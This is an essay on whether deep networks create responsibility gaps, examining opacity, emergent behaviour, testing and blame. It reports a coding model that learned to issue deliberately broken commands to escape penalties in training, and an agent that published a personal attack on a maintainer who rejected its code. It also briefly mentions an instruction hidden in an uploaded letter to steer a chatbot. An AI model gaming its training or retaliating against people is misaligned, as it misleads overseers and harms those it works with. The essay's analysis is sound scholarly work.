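# Opacity, emergent capabilities and unpredictability of deep networks in the responsibility gap argument

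## The original argument and the terms it needs

A responsibility gap arises when blame seems appropriate for a harm but no person meets the conditions for being blamed. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which discusses machines that learn, such as elevators that adapt to the traffic in a building. He argued that their makers and operators cannot predict what such machines will do, so nobody can fairly blame them for the results. The debate has since moved to deep neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots and image generators. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), rejects the idea of a gap but describes the worry much as its defenders do: the best-performing systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, so perhaps nobody has the control and foresight that responsibility requires.

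### Two conditions for blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person is blameworthy for a harm only if they meet two conditions. One, the knowledge (or epistemic) condition, is that they knew, or should have known, that their conduct could cause the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button that he mistakes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameless unless his ignorance was his own fault, as it might be if he had overlooked a warning sign above the button.

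The control condition requires that the person had enough power over what happened to have prevented it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives, as a partial answer, the standard account that this power is the ability to have done otherwise. A passenger who sees the driver about to run a red light may know what will happen and still lack that ability.

Matthias uses "control" to cover both conditions. In his sense, control requires knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having alternative courses of action, so a failure to predict already counts as a failure of control. He also rarely distinguishes moral from legal responsibility, although the law can make a person pay for a harm without blaming them for it.

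### From the operating manual to the gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where the operating manual determines who is responsible for what. The manual specifies how the machine will react to which inputs, so the operator can predict and control it. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for whatever it does within the specification, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything outside it. Even a candle has an implicit manual of this sort. A man who burns down his house with a candle that behaves normally is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

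Matthias illustrates how less control means less responsibility with a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks we would not blame the technician or anyone else, and society absorbs such losses through taxes and insurance. Matthias says little about what separates this sort of accident from a gap. By the definition above, a gap differs because blame seems called for but nobody is a fitting target for it.

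Learning machines break the arrangement because their behaviour changes as they learn, so no manual stays accurate. Matthias's clearest case is the elevator. Adaptive elevators were already in use in 2004, typically with neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and shifts towards those that score well. Suppose such an elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own parameters since installation to suit the building's traffic. Even if the manufacturer can prove mathematically that the software will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, the proof does not help it predict or prevent this particular wait. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the manufacturer responsible for the delay.

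He adds that such errors are not defects in workmanship, because a system that learns by trial and error where it operates will make errors there. A designer who wants it to learn has to permit them.

Matthias then generalises from elevators to the history of programming, in which influence gradually shifts from the designer to the program's surroundings. The author of a conventional program writes every line and can inspect it afterwards. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer loses track of the order of execution but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores its knowledge in a large table of numbers, from which nobody can read it directly. Later authors rely on this point much more than Matthias did. In genetic programming, software breeds and selects other programs, so designers don't even write the program that solves the problem.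 An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it.

This leaves society with two options. It can give up such machines, which Matthias regards as unrealistic because no simple, checkable program can handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis. Or it can keep them and face harms that it cannot blame on anyone under its traditional ideas of responsibility. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of the dangers. The manufacturer could therefore be blamed for the decision to sell even if no one could be blamed for the particular wait.

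### What a deep neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. For a neuron with three inputs,

output = f(w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + w₃i₃).

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A deep network has many layers. A network's parameters, which are its weights and a few similar numbers, determine how it responds to any input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might learn to combine these into faces or objects, without any engineer having written a rule for either.

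The parameters come from training. Engineers usually start with random values and then apply gradient descent. For each batch of examples, this procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. It then works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a short way in the direction that lowers it:

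new w = w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w),

where η is the size of the step. Take a toy network with a single parameter, whose output is simply w times the input. An input of 2 should give 6, but w stands at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope at that point is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the output to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3, the right answer, although nobody typed it in. Training a large model means doing this for billions of parameters at once, over enormous quantities of data.

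A large language model is a deep network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

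The prompt is the text given to the finished model. To produce a reply, software runs the network on the prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose that after the words "take this tablet with" the model gives "water" a probability of 0.7 and "milk" 0.2. About one reply in five will continue with "milk". A reply produced this way is called a sampled output, and the same prompt can produce a different one next time even though no parameter has changed.

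Three parties share the roles that Matthias divided between manufacturer and operator. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user gives it inputs.

Most deployed models have fixed parameters while in use, so later authors who wanted to keep Matthias's conclusion had to find another source of unpredictability. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of methods for models that keep learning, observe that the computation a model uses to answer a query usually leaves the system unchanged. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, give the practical reasons: every update to the weights needs training infrastructure, risks erasing old abilities and requires new safety tests.

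There are exceptions, and they come close to Matthias's elevator. Tablan and colleagues gave a customer-service agent an external memory without changing its weights. The agent recorded lessons there after each attempt at a simulated banking task, and its only feedback was whether the attempt had succeeded. It succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent without the memory. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they tested only one domain, but a product can evidently change after delivery even if its network is frozen.

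Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does update the weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe retraining a coding model on its users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At one stage the model learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. The engineers had not planned for this, which is Matthias's point. But they found the problem and changed the scoring, and they test every new version before release, which the elevator manufacturer in his example had no chance to do. In an earlier post about the same method, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) called their approach unusual and wrote that most other providers release a new model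 only every few months.

### Three grades of impossibility

"Nobody could have predicted it" can mean that prediction was impossible in principle, infeasible or not yet achieved. Something is impossible in principle if no method could ever do it. For example, nobody can share seven eggs equally between two people without breaking one. Something is infeasible if a method exists but no real actor could carry it out. A person could count the grains of sand on a beach one by one, but would not live long enough to finish. Something is not yet achieved if nobody has done it so far, as with a cure for the common cold.

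The grade of impossibility affects how good an excuse it makes. Impossibility in principle excuses everyone permanently, whereas the excuse of infeasibility weakens as methods become more efficient. Someone who argues that something has not yet been achieved may have to explain why they did not wait until it was. Each premise in the following sections gets one of these grades.

Matthias's argument supports a weaker premise than the one he states. He writes that the manufacturer or operator is "in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". But when he lists the situations in which human supervision fails, he says it is impossible "either in principle or for economic reasons", and several of his cases are economic. A rural clinic that relies on a diagnostic machine, for example, has no pathologist to check the results because pathologists are scarce and expensive. Santoni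 de Sio and Mecacci (2021) summarise his claim as saying that learning systems make prediction and control very difficult if not impossible, which covers both the weaker and the stronger premise.

The elevator's unpredictability is not of the top grade either. A manufacturer who kept a copy of the software and fed it the same calls, with the same random choices, would get the same settings and could watch the copy neglect the 34th floor. The manufacturer does not know next month's calls in advance, but that alone does not make the elevator unpredictable. A thermostat's maker does not know next month's weather, yet the thermostat is predictable because its maker can state in advance what it will do at each temperature. The elevator's response depends on its whole history, and there are too many possible histories to tabulate, so full prediction is infeasible.

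A designer may be able to control a system without predicting what it will do. A fixed rule that no passenger waits longer than five minutes would have prevented the executive's half-hour wait, whatever the elevator had learned. Matthias could correctly answer that a system that learns by trial still has to make mistakes, but the designer can limit how large they become.

### Foreseeing the kind and foreseeing the instance

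A person can know that a type of failure will occur at some rate without knowing that a particular output will fail. The first is foreseeing the kind, and the second is foreseeing the instance. For example, a postal service can estimate how many letters it will lose next year without knowing which ones.

Matthias addresses the difference between statistical prediction and prediction of individual cases in a footnote. He allows that one can predict the influence of a machine's surroundings statistically. For example, 97% of elevators might operate within 1% of their optimal performance. But he writes that such a figure guarantees nothing about the remaining errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. His argument therefore needs the premise that blame requires foresight of the particular error, and he offers little defence of that premise beyond the footnote.

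The premise is demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a debate in which some philosophers would blame John for Mary's broken arm only if he believed that she might break an arm, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. Neither side requires him to have been certain that it would happen.

One of Matthias's own cases fits his premise badly. He describes a system that looks for cancer cells in images of lung biopsies. Its designers made missed cancers highly improbable by accepting more false alarms, so they foresaw the kind of error and even chose it. Matthias excuses them because they did the best they could, and because society accepts a risky technology when it knows the limits beforehand. Both reasons would apply equally to a machine that had never learned anything.

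## How the argument was restated for deep networks

Matthias based his argument on machines that keep learning while in use. Authors who restated it for deep networks based it instead on the networks being too large and complex for anyone to understand.

### From learning to opacity

The argument changed gradually. When the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007, he still assumed a machine that learns from experience. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, retell his example of an aircraft that picks its own targets and bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own rather than by mistake. Sparrow thought that blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He didn't think the commanding officer deserved the blame either, and concluded that states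 should prohibit such weapons.

In a 2016 survey of the ethics of algorithms, Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues dropped the assumption that the algorithm learns. As Kneer and Christen summarise it, they traced the difficulty of predicting algorithmic decisions to opacity or complexity. For example, tax software with a million lines of code does not learn, but perhaps none of the hundreds of people who wrote it know what it will do with an unusual tax return. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which builds on the survey, concludes that it is difficult to find the cause of a harm and assign blame when AI systems behave unexpectedly.

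That difficulty arises after the harm, whereas Matthias's manufacturer lacked foresight before it. If an investigator cannot establish which of three companies caused a crash, one of them may still be to blame. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr likewise holds that a gap exists only if nobody is responsible, not if somebody is and we don't know who.

### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people had used the term "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The culpability gap is the one Matthias had in mind. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their decisions to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a computer-assisted diagnosis. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency.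 An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or cannot fulfil it.

Opacity contributes to the gaps in culpability, moral accountability and public accountability, but it is never the only cause. In public administration, some obstacles are organisational and legal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite cases in some US states where private contractors could not or would not disclose why their software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits. Even a readable program would not help a citizen if the contractor refused to show it to her. Opacity has least to do with the active responsibility gap, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace mainly to training, motivation and professional culture. Their example is a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its side effects are not her concern.

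They also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large bureaucracies and companies already caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no individual seemed to deserve blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A self-driving car adds more hands, since its behaviour may depend on the manufacturer, two or three software suppliers, data from other drivers and several public agencies. It also adds opacity, which makes it harder for any of these people to meet the conditions for blame.

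Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that culpability gaps can occur, but they reject Matthias's view that the problem is intractable, which they call fatalism. They also reject deflationism, their name for the view that the gap is neither new nor a real problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended a version of deflationism in 2016. They argued that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse although everybody took reasonable precautions, and that it can accept the same from AI if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges, which is the point in dispute.

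### Explanations owed to those affected

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, uses Aristotle to connect opacity to the knowledge condition. Aristotle lists the instrument a person is using among the things they can be ignorant of. Coeckelbergh applies this to a judge who relies on a program's estimate that an offender is likely to commit another crime. The program's developers know in general how it works, but even they cannot say how it reached its estimate for this offender. So in a sense the judge does not know what she is doing.

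Coeckelbergh does not conclude that ignorance excuses someone who relies on an opaque program. He writes that relying on one is at least morally problematic, and may even be a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. Opacity can therefore be a reason to blame people as well as an excuse. He assumes that machines cannot be responsible and that responsibility stays with the humans who develop and use them. He is less sure about systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene, such as automated missile defences, and asks whether society should build them at all.

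His main addition concerns the person affected by the decision. The offender can rightly ask the judge why she imposed a longer sentence, and she owes him an answer even if the sentence was correct. The program needs to be transparent enough for her to give one, but it doesn't need to be completely transparent, because people don't list every cause when they explain their own decisions either. This reason for wanting explainable systems has nothing to do with foreseeing harm. A developer could make a system explainable enough for this purpose and still be unable to predict its next failure.

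*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* relies more heavily on the knowledge condition. It accepts that gaps exist and argues that closing them often requires a human who is directly responsible for each decision based on an AI system's output. To be responsible, that person must have an explanation of the system's recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think such an explanation isn't sufficient, because experts may be able to explain a complex system only after the harm has occurred. They also think it isn't necessary, because a person who knows a system's limits, including that nobody can interpret it, may know enough to deserve blame for using it.

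### Versions for language models

Löhr has written a version of the argument for chatbots. He repeats that learning systems and unreadable networks reduce prediction and control, but his own argument starts from what people do by speaking. A person who makes a statement owes the listener a true one. Suppose a chatbot tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 p.m., but that is the start time in Hong Kong. A friend who made this mistake would owe her an apology. Löhr argues that the chatbot cannot owe her anything on our usual idea of responsibility, and that nobody else made the statement. Other philosophers treat the chatbot as a proxy for its owner, but he thinks this does not make sense of the conversation. He would rather widen our concept of responsibility to include chatbots than deny that they speak.

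Löhr endorses this "speech act responsibility gap" and claims that it exists even if critics are right that there is no gap with self-driving cars. But it differs from Matthias's gap, because the complaint is that nobody vouches for the statement, which could be true even if the company had known that its chatbot confuses time zones. Löhr's argument therefore does little to support the claim that harms from deep networks are unforeseeable. He also describes companion apps as adjusting their networks to each user, which, as noted earlier, most products do not do.

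In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) base their version of the argument on language models with fixed weights, which people consult about money, health or relationships. In their account, a reply depends on the weights, the prompt and the random sampling, and each call is independent of the last unless other software supplies a memory. They write that it is "practically impossible" to explain precisely why a model chose a particular sequence of words, that is, infeasible but not impossible in principle. They also describe two failures as emergent: hallucination, which is fluent but false output, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user too readily. By "emergent" they mean that these behaviours arise from training without anyone having decided on them, not that smaller models lacked them.

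They endorse the idea of a gap because neither the developers nor the service providers nor the users individually control a specific output. Two of their own remarks weaken this conclusion. First, they say that responsible people and organisations do exist in the background, but that users have no single one they could hold to account like a human counsellor. Second, they call hallucination and sycophancy "structural, not accidental". A developer who knows that a failure is structural can foresee that it will occur, though not in which reply. Bertina and Shakeri trace sycophancy to training that rewards what users like, and a developer can change what the training rewards.

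Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, extend the worry to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they drew up 20 conditions under which accountability fails. By accountability they mean an obligation to explain one's conduct to others and face consequences, which covers more than blame. They argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", but allow that it may become possible if the arrangement changes.

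Their main case is an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected the agent's proposed change to the code. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Neither its operator nor outside observers could determine why, and nobody could identify the operator for more than a week. Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of their 20 conditions in OpenClaw, but they write that the operator could have prevented the behaviour. By Löhr's test, there was therefore no responsibility gap, although the culprit was unidentified.

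Opacity is central to the framework of Nguyen and colleagues because it makes a system harder to supervise and lets knowledge of it decay more easily over time. Some of this opacity exists because companies keep their models secret to protect their business. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that describing AI as "too complex to govern" can shield the people behind it from responsibility. The premise that nobody can foresee or control these systems benefits those who sell them, which is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting it.

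### The argument in numbered premises

None of these authors states the whole argument in the form that deep networks call for, though Kneer and Christen come close. In what they call the Root Argument, self-learning systems cannot be morally responsible, and in certain situations no programmer, user or owner can justly be held responsible either, so responsibility gaps can arise. They use the argument to study how people assign blame but do not defend it.

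1. A person deserves blame for a harmful output of a network only if they could foresee it and had the power to prevent it, unless some other fault of theirs led to the harm.
2. Deep networks sometimes deny this foresight and control to every person involved, however careful, for five reasons: opacity, emergent capabilities, distribution shift, adversarial inputs and random sampling.
3. In some of these cases, harm occurs although nobody committed any other fault, such as testing the network carelessly or releasing it recklessly.
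4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harms that deep networks cause.

Premise 3 is necessary because a person who had no control at the moment of the harm may still be to blame for something earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he chose to drink and drive.

The conclusion establishes a gap only if blame also seems called for. In *Responsibility gaps*, Da Silva (2024) requires a robust intuition that somebody bears responsibility. Kneer and Christen tested part of this with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany, who read a story based on Sparrow's example. They judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI system. People do not seem to regard such a killing as a mere accident when a machine replaces the human.

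Matthias and Sparrow accept this kind of conclusion for learning machines, and Bertina and Shakeri accept a looser form of it for language models. Kiener sets out the worry in order to reject it. Kneer and Christen list several other philosophers who question whether responsibility gaps exist, including Daniel Tigard, Peter Königs and Johannes Himmelreich.

### Which condition each reason threatens

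Suppose a housing charity puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, and she loses her home. The AI company that trained the model is the developer, the charity is the deployer and the tenant is the user. The five reasons would apply to this case in different ways.

| Reason | Condition it threatens | How it might apply to the chatbot |
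|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Knowledge | Nobody can tell from the model's parameters that it will get this deadline wrong. |
| Emergent capabilities | Knowledge, especially before training | A larger version starts to give detailed legal advice, which smaller versions could not do. |
| Distribution shift | Knowledge | The law changed after the developer collected the training data. |
| Adversarial inputs | Mainly control | The landlord hides an instruction to the chatbot in a letter that the tenant uploads. |
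| Random sampling | Both, but only for the single reply | The chatbot usually gives the right date, and this tenant happened to get a wrong one. |

Some of the reasons still leave somebody to blame. If the landlord tampered with the letter, he knew what he was doing. An adversarial input may excuse the developer, but somebody usually wrote it, and premise 2 has to hold for everyone involved, including the writer.

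Each person's ignorance of some relevant fact is also not enough to satisfy premise 3. The developer may know that the training data predate the new law without knowing that a housing charity uses the model. The charity knows that the law has changed but may not know how old the data are. Neither alone could have predicted the wrong deadline, but a short exchange of information would have revealed the risk. If they should have shared what they knew, their failure to do so was a fault, and the case fails premise 3.

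The five reasons are also not independent. Suppose a network that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones has learned to rely on the yellowish light of the packing shed where it was trained. Someone who could read this rule in the parameters would know that the network will fail under white lamps and that a yellow torch could be used to fool it. Distribution shift and adversarial inputs therefore take people by surprise partly because they cannot read the network. The same may be true of some emergent capabilities, if early signs of them are present in a smaller model's parameters. A method for reading networks would weaken several of the five reasons at once, so a defender of premise 2 cannot treat them as five separate pieces of evidence.

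The exception is unpredictability that comes from random sampling. Even if we understood the housing chatbot completely and knew that it gives the wrong deadline in exactly 1% of replies, we would not know whether the next tenant will get a wrong one. But we would know the risk, and the charity could decide whether to accept it.

Opacity also doesn't guarantee unpredictability. Most drivers could not explain how a gearbox works, but they know what the car will do when they change gear. Opacity matters for blame only when people can't find out how the system will behave in some other way, such as by testing it.

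### How careful the developer has to be

Since the knowledge condition includes what a person should have known, premise 2 has to hold for a careful developer. Showing that the average developer failed to foresee the harm would not be enough. Kneer and Christen illustrate the standard with a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. If she skips the checks, her surprise is no excuse, even if most drivers skip them too.

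Testing gives a simple illustration. Suppose that the housing chatbot gets one answer in 2,000 badly wrong. If a typical developer tries 1,000 realistic questions, the probability of seeing no such error is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61.

So the typical developer will probably miss the error. A more careful one who asks 20,000 questions and has every answer checked would miss it only about once in 22,000 attempts. If 20,000 is a reasonable number of questions to ask, the typical developer should have known about the error, and premise 2 fails. If the chatbot makes the error only once in 100 million answers, even the careful developer will almost certainly miss it, and premise 2 may be true of that error.

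Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to letting engineers decide how much care is enough. Experts may honestly believe that they did all that anyone could reasonably expect, when a well-informed outsider would disagree. They cite medical negligence as a warning, since courts there have tended to stop relying only on the profession's own opinion of good practice.

A careful developer can also decide not to release the model. This creates a tension between premises 2 and 3. As more people learn that deep networks are unpredictable, it becomes easier to show that nobody foresaw a particular failure, but harder to argue that releasing the network was not a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads although she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They think that she can deserve blame for that decision even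 if she could not foresee a particular crash. They find it more controversial to blame the engineers who developed it, because engineers have less power over such decisions.

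## Unreadable internals and the knowledge condition

Anyone with access to a deep network can print every parameter in it, but not even an expert can tell from the printout what the network has learned or when it will go wrong. Whether this excuses someone depends on which facts they couldn't learn from the parameters and whether they could have learned them in some other way.

### Why a printout is not an explanation

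Deep networks are hard to read partly because a single neuron usually doesn't stand for one thing. A network typically represents far more features, which are properties of the input such as whether a photograph shows a dog, than it has neurons. It fits them in by storing each feature as a pattern across several neurons, so a single neuron plays a part in many features. Researchers call this superposition.

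Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to record whether a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle or an umbrella. It could use these patterns:

| Photograph shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Umbrella | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a dog, the next layer multiplies the two values by the dog pattern, adds the products and sets a negative total to zero. A photograph of a dog gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. A photograph of a bicycle gives −0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5, which becomes zero. The checks for bicycles and umbrellas do the same with their patterns, so two neurons can represent three features. But an engineer who sees only that neuron 1 is at −0.5 cannot tell whether the photograph shows a bicycle or an umbrella.

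If a photograph shows two of these things, their patterns add up and each check gives a weaker result, about 0.5. If it shows all three, the patterns cancel out, both neurons are at zero, and the network detects nothing. This rarely matters if the three seldom appear together, so training can settle on such a scheme. A tester who used photographs of one object at a time would miss the failure, but someone who knew the patterns could work it out by hand.

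With two neurons, a patient person could discover the patterns by trying different photographs. A large model has billions of parameters, and nobody has a list of its features. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* argues that size alone is enough to make a model's outputs inexplicable. He takes a small model that people can follow, adds one property of deep networks, and checks whether the model becomes unreadable. For example, a decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. A tree with four rules is easy to follow, but nobody could follow a million, even though each rule would still be plain. A small tree remains readable if its rules use continuous quantities such as height.

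If Søgaard is right, any sufficiently large program is opaque, even one that involves no neural network or learning, such as the tax software in the previous section. If opacity alone removed responsibility, it would therefore also excuse the makers of much conventional software, which few people would accept.

### Opaque to whom

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The supplier of a credit-scoring program may keep its code secret. Even if the supplier publishes the code, most borrowers cannot read it. If the program is a learned model, even specialists may be unable to follow it because of its scale and the way machine learning works.

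Secrecy gives the supplier no excuse, because the supplier knows what it is hiding. For outsiders, access is not yet achieved, since the supplier could publish the program. Expertise is also not yet achieved for a bank that cannot read the program, because the bank can hire an expert. For borrowers in general, expertise is infeasible, because they cannot all learn to program before applying for a loan.

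Deep learning itself makes networks opaque, but how opaque depends on what we want to know. Following all the arithmetic by hand is infeasible. A model with 70 billion parameters typically does at least 70 billion multiplications for each token, and a person doing one per second without a break would need about 2,200 years. Understanding the model well enough to foresee its important failures is a more modest aim. Researchers have not yet achieved it, though they are developing tools for interpreting networks.

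In a passage that DataEthics quotes, Burrell recommends combining several remedies, including audits, more transparent alternatives and education. The availability of alternatives matters for blame, because a bank that buys an unreadable program when a readable one would work as well has helped cause its own ignorance.

*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) quotes a definition of opacity from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Both forms are relative to the knower, so a simulation that is essentially opaque to humans might be transparent to a creature that could quickly check a trillion sums.

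"Essential opacity", as used here, means that checking the steps one by one is possible in principle but infeasible for humans, who are too slow and short-lived to do it.

Beisbart objects that Humphreys doesn't say which elements are relevant. If they are large stages of the simulation, they are few and scientists can know their results. If they are single additions, there are too many to know, but it is unclear why anyone should need to know each one. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits questions of blame better, because a developer can know that a chatbot gives wrong deadlines without knowing any particular multiplication.

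According to a paraphrase of Humphreys on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), the person must also be able to follow the steps in time for the decision. The paraphrase treats this as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the cost of checking it. Such ignorance is partly a choice, so a hospital that saves money by not checking a diagnostic program may be to blame for what it fails to notice.

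### What opacity takes away

Opacity may prevent people from knowing that a failure will occur, knowing why it occurred, or giving reasons for relying on the output. Each of these affects the knowledge condition differently.

The knowledge condition concerns foresight, so it depends on knowing that a failure will occur. A developer who cannot predict a failure from the network's parameters may still learn of it through tests.

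A person can be to blame for a failure without knowing why it occurred. Suppose a man's brakes fail every few weeks and no mechanic can find the cause. If he keeps driving and hits somebody, he can't excuse himself by saying that he doesn't know what is wrong with the brakes. Knowing the cause matters more for preventing the next accident, because a repair that leaves the cause in place may not work. The cause of a network's failure may be hard to find even in the training data. Søgaard notes that if two networks start from different random values and train on the same data in the same order, different examples will influence them.

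People can be blamed for relying on an output when they cannot give reasons for doing so, as in the case of Coeckelbergh's judge. A doctor who follows a diagnostic program without any evidence that it works is reckless. But that evidence need not explain how the program works.

### Reliability without insight

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this last point for computer simulations in 2018. As Beisbart reports, they argued that simulations can produce knowledge despite being opaque. On this view, scientists can establish that a process is reliable without being able to check each step. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, yet they knew a good deal about its benefits and risks. The philosopher Alex London uses the same comparison to defend opaque diagnostic systems.

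The reply largely refutes the claim that opacity removes foresight. If tests show that a program misses 2% of tumours, the hospital knows it will miss some, even if no one understands why. But a record of reliability provides only limited information.

A system's overall accuracy can hide a group for whom it works badly. A program that is right about 97% of 10,000 patients could be right about only 60% of a group of 200, since 80 errors in that group and 220 among everyone else total 300, or 3%. A careful developer would check each group separately, but Kevin Baum and three colleagues point out in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* that developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, so they cannot easily test for bias based on them.

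The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because aspirin has the same ingredient every year, whereas a developer may replace a model every few months, and the old test results may not apply to the new model. Durán has since written that it is hard to judge an algorithm's scientific merits by the usual means, such as its connection to established knowledge or its fit with the data.

Transparency does not guarantee foresight either. Suppose we start with a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until we reach 1. A child can understand this rule completely. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. This difference is not obvious from the rule, and the practical way to discover it is to do the calculation. A fully readable network might surprise its makers in the same way, so making networks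 readable would not by itself give developers the foresight that Matthias thought they lacked.

### The hiring manager and the radiologist

Opacity seems most likely to excuse a person who disagrees with a system and cannot find out why it produced its output. Baum and his colleagues discuss Herbert, a manager who uses an accredited program to help him choose between job applicants. In the simplest version, he follows its advice and rejects April, a Black woman, not knowing that the program is biased against Black women. Baum and his colleagues conclude that he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her, because he was in no position to know that he was doing so.

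In a second version, Herbert thinks April is one of the three best applicants, but his reasons are not conclusive. The program leaves her off its list, perhaps because it is biased or perhaps because it has detected a pattern he missed, such as people with her qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Since he can't tell which, either choice would be arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for his choice. They see a dilemma for anyone who puts a human in charge of an unexplained program. If the human agrees with the program, its advice was pointless, and if the two disagree, the human may be unable to decide responsibly.

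If the program gave its reasons, as they recommend, Herbert could see whether it had a fact wrong, perhaps about April's work experience, or whether it weighed the same facts differently from him.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a more accurate system classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies.

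The radiologist is better placed than Herbert because he knows how earlier disagreements turned out; a biopsy can usually show who was right about a tumour. In a footnote, Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can lessen the problem, though it does not help if human and program have equally good records, or if nobody can measure success, as often happens in hiring.

A track record can also count against deferring. Suppose that half of the tumours the radiologist sees are malignant, that the system classifies 95% of each kind correctly and he classifies 90%, and that their errors are independent. Among 2,000 patients, 1,000 have malignant tumours. The system will call the tumour benign while he correctly suspects cancer in

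1,000 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 45 of these cases.

Among the 1,000 patients with benign tumours, the same disagreement will arise in

1,000 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 95 cases.

So when the two disagree in this way, the patient has cancer in 45 cases out of 140, or almost a third. The system is right more often than he is, but if he always defers, he will miss 45 cancers to spare 95 people a biopsy. That looks like a bad policy. If the system were right 99.9% of the time, fewer than one in a hundred of these patients would have cancer, and deferring might be reasonable. Either way, he can know the risk he is taking without seeing inside the system. An explanation might help him identify which patients are among the 45, and so foresee a particular error, but he can foresee that kind of error without one.

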